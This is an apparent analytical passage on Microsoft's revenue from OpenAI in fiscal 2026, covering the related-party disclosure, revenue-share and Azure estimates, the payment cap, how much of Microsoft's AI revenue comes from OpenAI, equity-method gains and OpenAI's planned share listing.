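Neither company has published how much OpenAI pays in revenue share, but Microsoft's annual filing of 29 July 2026 gives a total that includes it. Microsoft reported $24.1 billion of fiscal 2026 revenue from "commercial arrangements with OpenAI, inclusive of revenue-sharing payments". OpenAI still owed Microsoft $6.0 billion when that fiscal year ended on 30 June. Microsoft put its stake in OpenAI at about 25%.

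The $24.1 billion was about 7% of Microsoft's revenue for the year. In the next quarter, to 30 September, Microsoft's revenue from OpenAI was $10 billion, or about 11% of its total. That was about two-thirds more than the fiscal 2026 quarterly average of $6.0 billion. Bishop pointed out that the $10 billion was more than Microsoft made from Xbox, from search and advertising, or from Windows PC licences and Surface devices combined.

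OpenAI's leaked accounts show $17.2 billion of expenses to Microsoft. This figure fits the trend because the accounts end six months before the end of Microsoft's fiscal year.

### The accounting rule on related parties

Microsoft made the disclosure under ASC 850, the American accounting rule on related parties. Related parties are companies or people with close enough ties that one may influence the other's decisions. They may not bargain as hard as strangers would, so investors need to know how much business they do together. The rule requires a company to disclose the nature of the relationship, the dollar amounts of material transactions, and what the parties owe each other.

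OpenAI is a related party of Microsoft because Microsoft accounts for its stake in OpenAI under the equity method. Companies use this method when they have significant influence over a business but don't control it, which usually means owning between 20% and 50% of it.

The rule doesn't explain why Microsoft disclosed the sum when it did. Microsoft recorded equity-method losses on OpenAI in fiscal 2024 and 2025, so OpenAI was already a related party then. Yet this was the first time Microsoft had disclosed the sum, according to The Next Web's *Microsoft’s AI business is booming*. Its previous annual filing, in July 2025, mentioned "reciprocal revenue-sharing arrangements" without an amount, as a reader pointed out to Deep Quarry, an accounting newsletter.

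Microsoft may have disclosed the sum because it had become too large to leave out. Olga Usvyatsky, an accounting researcher, suggested to Bloomberg that the disclosure may have been related to OpenAI's plans to list its shares. That is plausible, because a listing would require OpenAI to publish its own figures for the same transactions, and investors would compare them with Microsoft's.

Microsoft disclosed only its revenue from OpenAI and the balance OpenAI owed. It did not disclose how much it had paid OpenAI before April 2026, presumably because a few hundred million dollars is not material to a company of its size. The related-party passage also omits the 20% rate and the cap.

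Microsoft may soon have to disclose more detail under a different rule. American companies must disclose in their annual reports when one customer accounts for 10% or more of revenue, and which parts of the business that revenue belongs to. OpenAI accounted for less than 10% of Microsoft's revenue in fiscal 2026 but more than 10% in the September quarter.

### How much of the total is revenue share

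Because Microsoft's total also includes OpenAI's purchases of Azure computing, one has to estimate the revenue share from OpenAI's sales over the same months.

OpenAI's revenue was about $8.8 billion in the second half of 2025 and $12.4 billion in the first half of 2026, a total of $21.2 billion over Microsoft's fiscal 2026.

The table estimates the revenue share in two ways. The first applies a 20% rate to all of OpenAI's revenue. The second applies it to only 70% of that revenue, the proportion that the leaked payments for early 2025 suggested.

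| | Fiscal year to June 2026 | Quarter to September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's revenue from OpenAI | $24.1 billion | $10 billion |
| OpenAI's own revenue | $21.2 billion | $10 billion |
| Revenue share, if OpenAI owes it on everything | $4.2 billion | $2.0 billion |
| Revenue share, if OpenAI owes it on 70% | $3.0 billion | $1.4 billion |
| Revenue share as a part of Microsoft's total | 12% to 18% | 14% to 20% |
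| What remains, mostly Azure | $19.9 billion to $21.1 billion | $8.0 billion to $8.6 billion |

I.e. at least four-fifths of what Microsoft books from OpenAI is probably payment for services.

The lower estimates now look more likely than they did from the 2025 documents alone. OpenAI's revenue reached about $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, about 2.6 times that of a year earlier, according to 金融界's *OpenAI季度营收首次达到100亿美元* (2026), a Chinese summary of Bloomberg's reporting. That implies revenue of about $3.85 billion in the third quarter of 2025. OpenAI's net payment to Microsoft for that quarter was $411 million, according to the leaked figures. Adding a quarter of the $303 million that Microsoft paid OpenAI that year gives a gross share of about $487 million, or less than 13% of OpenAI's revenue.

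OpenAI seems to have paid well under 20% of its total revenue in each of the first three quarters of 2025. This makes it less likely that a single large deal in the first half of the year caused the shortfall. Revenue in those quarters leaves only about $4.9 billion for the last quarter. Even if OpenAI owed a full 20% on that amount, its gross share for the year would be about $2.1 billion, compared with $2.6 billion if it had owed 20% on all its revenue.

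The estimates could be too low if the contract applies the 20% to the full price of sales through partners. There were few such sales before April 2026, so this matters more for the September quarter than for the fiscal year.

### Recorded revenue and cash

Microsoft's $24.1 billion is revenue it recorded, which can differ from the cash it received. If OpenAI delayed paying part of its revenue share, as the October 2025 agreement allowed, Microsoft would normally still record the whole share when OpenAI made each sale and treat the unpaid part as money owed to it.

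There are exceptions. If a customer has years to pay, accounting rules can require the seller to treat part of the price as interest and record that part later. Microsoft would also have to wait to record any amount it doubted OpenAI would ever pay. Microsoft hasn't published enough about the payment schedule to show whether either exception applies.

The $6.0 billion that OpenAI owed in June equals about three months of revenue at the year's average rate. Because the bills were growing, it was probably closer to two months of recent bills. Large customers often take that long to pay, so normal payment timing could explain the balance without any deferred revenue share.

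The amount OpenAI owed Microsoft did grow quickly, though. OpenAI's accounts show that it rose by about $2.4 billion over six months, to $3.64 billion at the end of 2025. The increase is close to 20% of OpenAI's revenue for those months, or $2.5 billion. It could have happened because OpenAI deferred its entire revenue share for half a year, or because its Azure bills rose by two-thirds and it kept paying them after the same delay. Since Microsoft's income from OpenAI had jumped by September, I don't think the figures make deferral much more likely than higher bills. Microsoft may also record amounts due in later years on a different line of its accounts.

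Subtracting the whole year-end balance from the year's revenue gives $18.1 billion. Microsoft must have collected at least that much cash from OpenAI during fiscal 2026, unless OpenAI had paid for some of the computing in advance.

### What the cap affects

The reported $38 billion cap comes to about $8.1 billion a year if spread evenly from late April 2026 to the end of 2030. That is a third of Microsoft's income from OpenAI in fiscal 2026, but only a fifth of the $40 billion that income would total over a year at the September quarter's rate.

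A full 20% of OpenAI's September-quarter revenue is $2.0 billion, almost exactly what it would pay each quarter if payments up to the cap were spread evenly. If its sales keep growing, OpenAI will pay faster than that and reach the cap early.

The cap doesn't limit what OpenAI pays for Azure. At least $8 billion of the $10 billion in the September figures would have remained if OpenAI had already reached the cap. At $8 billion a quarter, OpenAI would take nearly eight years to spend its $250 billion Azure commitment, which is more than six times the size of the cap.

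The cap could reduce Microsoft's income from OpenAI by a much larger proportion later. If OpenAI meets its long-term goals, the cap will save it about $35 billion in 2029 alone. OpenAI's Azure purchases at the September pace would bring Microsoft $32 billion that year, so the cap would remove about half of what Microsoft could otherwise have received. Azure purchases will probably grow too, which would make the proportion smaller. But OpenAI can now buy computing elsewhere, and the published terms don't require its Azure spending to grow as fast as its sales.

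### How much of Microsoft's AI business is OpenAI

The July disclosure started a debate about whether Microsoft depends too heavily on OpenAI as a customer. Bloomberg estimated that OpenAI accounted for more than half of Microsoft's AI revenue in fiscal 2026, and probably about 70%.

Microsoft did not publish AI revenue for the year, so Bloomberg estimated it. In April, Microsoft had put its AI business at an annual run rate (revenue over a short period, scaled up to a year) of more than $37 billion, according to Neowin's *Microsoft Q3 2026 Earnings* (2026). Bloomberg assumed that this rate kept growing by 123% a year, the pace Microsoft had reported for March. That gave AI revenue of roughly $34 billion for the twelve months to June, and $24.1 billion is 71% of that.

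Zitron, in *Microsoft Disclosures Suggest OpenAI Sales Account For Around 70% Of FY26 AI*, objected that Microsoft had not specified which period's revenue it annualized. The choice of period makes a modest difference. Treating $37 billion as four times the March quarter's revenue gives Bloomberg's figure of $34 billion. The table shows some alternatives.

| Assumption | Microsoft's AI revenue, fiscal 2026 | OpenAI's part |
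|---|---|---|
| $37 billion is four times the March quarter | $34 billion | 71% |
| $37 billion is twelve times the month of March | $32 billion | 75% |
| AI revenue for the whole year was $37 billion | $37 billion | 65% |
| As in the first row, but Microsoft doesn't count the revenue share as AI revenue | $34 billion | 58% |

OpenAI very likely supplied more than half of Microsoft's AI revenue that fiscal year. For its share to be lower, Microsoft's AI revenue would have had to exceed $48 billion. At Bloomberg's growth rate, the first three quarters brought in about $23 billion, so the June quarter would have needed about $25 billion, up from about $9 billion the quarter before. The main uncertainty is whether Microsoft counts all of OpenAI's spending in its AI total, because it hasn't published a definition.

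The 70% measures Microsoft's dependence on OpenAI as a customer. Bloomberg's total leaves only about $10 billion for everything else, including Copilot and the models Microsoft sells to developers. Many of those products run on OpenAI's technology, so Microsoft also depends on OpenAI as a supplier, which the 70% does not include.

Microsoft has tried to reduce both kinds of dependence. The Next Web cited Microsoft's own MAI models, a catalogue of more than 11,000 models for cloud customers and a $5 billion investment in Anthropic, OpenAI's main rival. But Jay Parikh, who runs an engineering group at Microsoft, told staff in a memo to use OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol by default in GitHub Copilot, the company's coding assistant, to get more value from Microsoft's spending. Microsoft owes OpenAI no royalty, which would help explain the instruction.

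Analysts disagreed about how worrying this is. Jackson Ader of KeyBanc wanted to know whether the revenue came from services sold to OpenAI or from the benefits of Microsoft's investment, and said he would view services more favourably. On the estimates above, services make up more than 80% of the revenue.

Zitron took the opposite view of the same services. He argued that Microsoft had spent $261.3 billion on capital projects since the start of 2022 and gained little except one customer that needs endless funding to pay its computing bills.

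His comparison is too harsh. Microsoft uses its data centres for all its cloud customers and expects servers to last up to six years and buildings up to fifteen, so it is unfair to compare several years of construction costs with a single year of revenue from OpenAI. Because Microsoft was short of capacity in 2026, it could probably also have rented much of the capacity OpenAI used to other customers.

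His claim about OpenAI's need for funding is better supported. During fiscal 2026, Microsoft recorded $24.1 billion from OpenAI, while OpenAI took in only $21.2 billion from its own customers. OpenAI's sales could not have covered what it paid Microsoft, even if it had no other expenses. Little of the difference can have come from Microsoft's own investments in OpenAI, which totaled only $11.9 billion over the seven years to June 2026, so most of it must have come from other investors.

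By the September quarter, OpenAI's revenue had caught up with the revenue Microsoft recorded from OpenAI, at $10 billion each. OpenAI's operating loss still rose from $10.1 billion to $10.9 billion, according to *OpenAI Is Sustaining Enormous Losses* (Landymore, 2026). As a share of revenue, the loss fell from 150% to 109%. Even so, OpenAI, Microsoft's largest AI customer, relies on new investment for now.

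### Why doubling the investment is not a profit

In May 2026, The Information reported that Microsoft had already received double its $13 billion investment in revenue from OpenAI. This is believable, because Microsoft received $9.5 billion through March 2025, according to Wetter's testimony, and $24.1 billion in fiscal 2026. Those amounts total $33.6 billion by June 2026, about 2.6 times the investment, without counting the quarter between the two periods.

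Microsoft has not necessarily doubled its money, because it had to spend money to supply what OpenAI bought. For example, a bakery might invest $13 in a café that then buys $26 of its bread. If the flour, wages and ovens for that bread cost $20, the bakery has made $6. It has not yet earned back its $13, although it still owns part of the café.

Microsoft's costs for the computing are not public, so the table uses three hypothetical profit margins to show what it might have earned from OpenAI in fiscal 2026. The table also assumes a full 20% revenue share of $4.2 billion, with no costs against that share.

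| Profit on each $100 of computing | Profit on computing | Revenue share | Total profit | Revenue share as a part of profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $10 | $2.0 billion | $4.2 billion | $6.2 billion | 68% |
| $25 | $5.0 billion | $4.2 billion | $9.2 billion | 46% |
| $35 | $7.0 billion | $4.2 billion | $11.2 billion | 38% |

In all of these cases, the year's profit is less than the $11.9 billion that Microsoft had invested, although it comes close in the last. The revenue share is less than a fifth of Microsoft's revenue from OpenAI but could easily be half of its profit from OpenAI, so reaching the cap would reduce that profit by a much larger percentage than the revenue.

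Microsoft also records gains and losses on its stake, separate from the $24.1 billion. In January 2026 it reported that the OpenAI investment had added $7.6 billion to its net income in one quarter, as Ammon News noted. For all of fiscal 2026 it recorded a net gain of $6.5 billion before tax, so it must have had losses on the stake in other quarters.

Most of the annual gain came from OpenAI's reorganisation in October 2025 and involved no payment from OpenAI. Microsoft values its claim at what it would receive if OpenAI distributed its net assets at book value. For example, if OpenAI has $10 billion of net assets and Microsoft is entitled to 32%, Microsoft's claim is worth $3.2 billion. If new investors then put in $40 billion and Microsoft's share falls to 27%, its claim rises to 27% of $50 billion, or $13.5 billion, and it records a gain of $10.3 billion.

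OpenAI's losses reduce the claim in the same way. Microsoft recorded net losses on its OpenAI investments of $1.5 billion in fiscal 2024 and $4.8 billion in fiscal 2025. Over the three years, the gains and losses nearly cancel out, leaving a net gain of $0.2 billion. These figures don't show how much the stake would sell for, which would be much easier to judge if OpenAI were listed on a stock market.

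### OpenAI's share offering

On 8 June 2026, OpenAI announced that it had confidentially submitted an S-1, the document a company must file with the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) before selling shares to the public. A confidential submission lets SEC staff review a draft before investors and competitors can read it. OpenAI said it was announcing the submission because it expected a leak, according to CBS News' *OpenAI says it filed confidential IPO*. The company had not decided on timing and wrote that "it may be a while".

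The submission may have had an immediate financial effect, because OpenAI could now give notice obliging Amazon to buy the remaining $35 billion of shares.

OpenAI has delayed its stock market listing. In September, Altman ruled out 2026, calling it "an ill-advised moment to go public" because of what was happening with AI safety (Ma, 2026, *Sam Altman confirms OpenAI won't go public this year*). The New York Times had reported in June that OpenAI was leaning towards 2027, mainly because SpaceX's shares had tumbled after their listing. By 1 December, OpenAI expected to list in the first half of 2027, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Delays IPO to First Half of 2027 as Fundraising Continues* (2026), which names no source.

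Meanwhile, OpenAI was still trying to raise money privately. It had cut its target from $30 billion to no more than $20 billion after investors showed less interest than it expected. At the September pace, $20 billion would cover two quarters of what Microsoft records from OpenAI.

OpenAI appears not to have published any version of its S-1 by early December, so the public has not yet learned anything from it about the contract with Microsoft. A public version would probably contain information about the contract, because companies must attach their material contracts to an S-1 and describe their dealings with any shareholder that owns more than 5%. They can black out terms that are not material and that they treat as private, much as Amazon did with a milestone in its agreement with OpenAI.

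OpenAI would find it hard to argue that the rate or the cap is immaterial, because investors can't forecast its 2028 profits without knowing whether it will still be paying Microsoft a fifth of its revenue. The definition of that revenue and the schedule for deferred payments may be easier to keep private, though audited accounts with a separate line for the revenue share would help investors work out both.

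SEC rules require a company to publish its S-1 at least 15 days before it starts presenting the offering to investors. If OpenAI lists by the end of June 2027, the main terms should therefore be public by early June.
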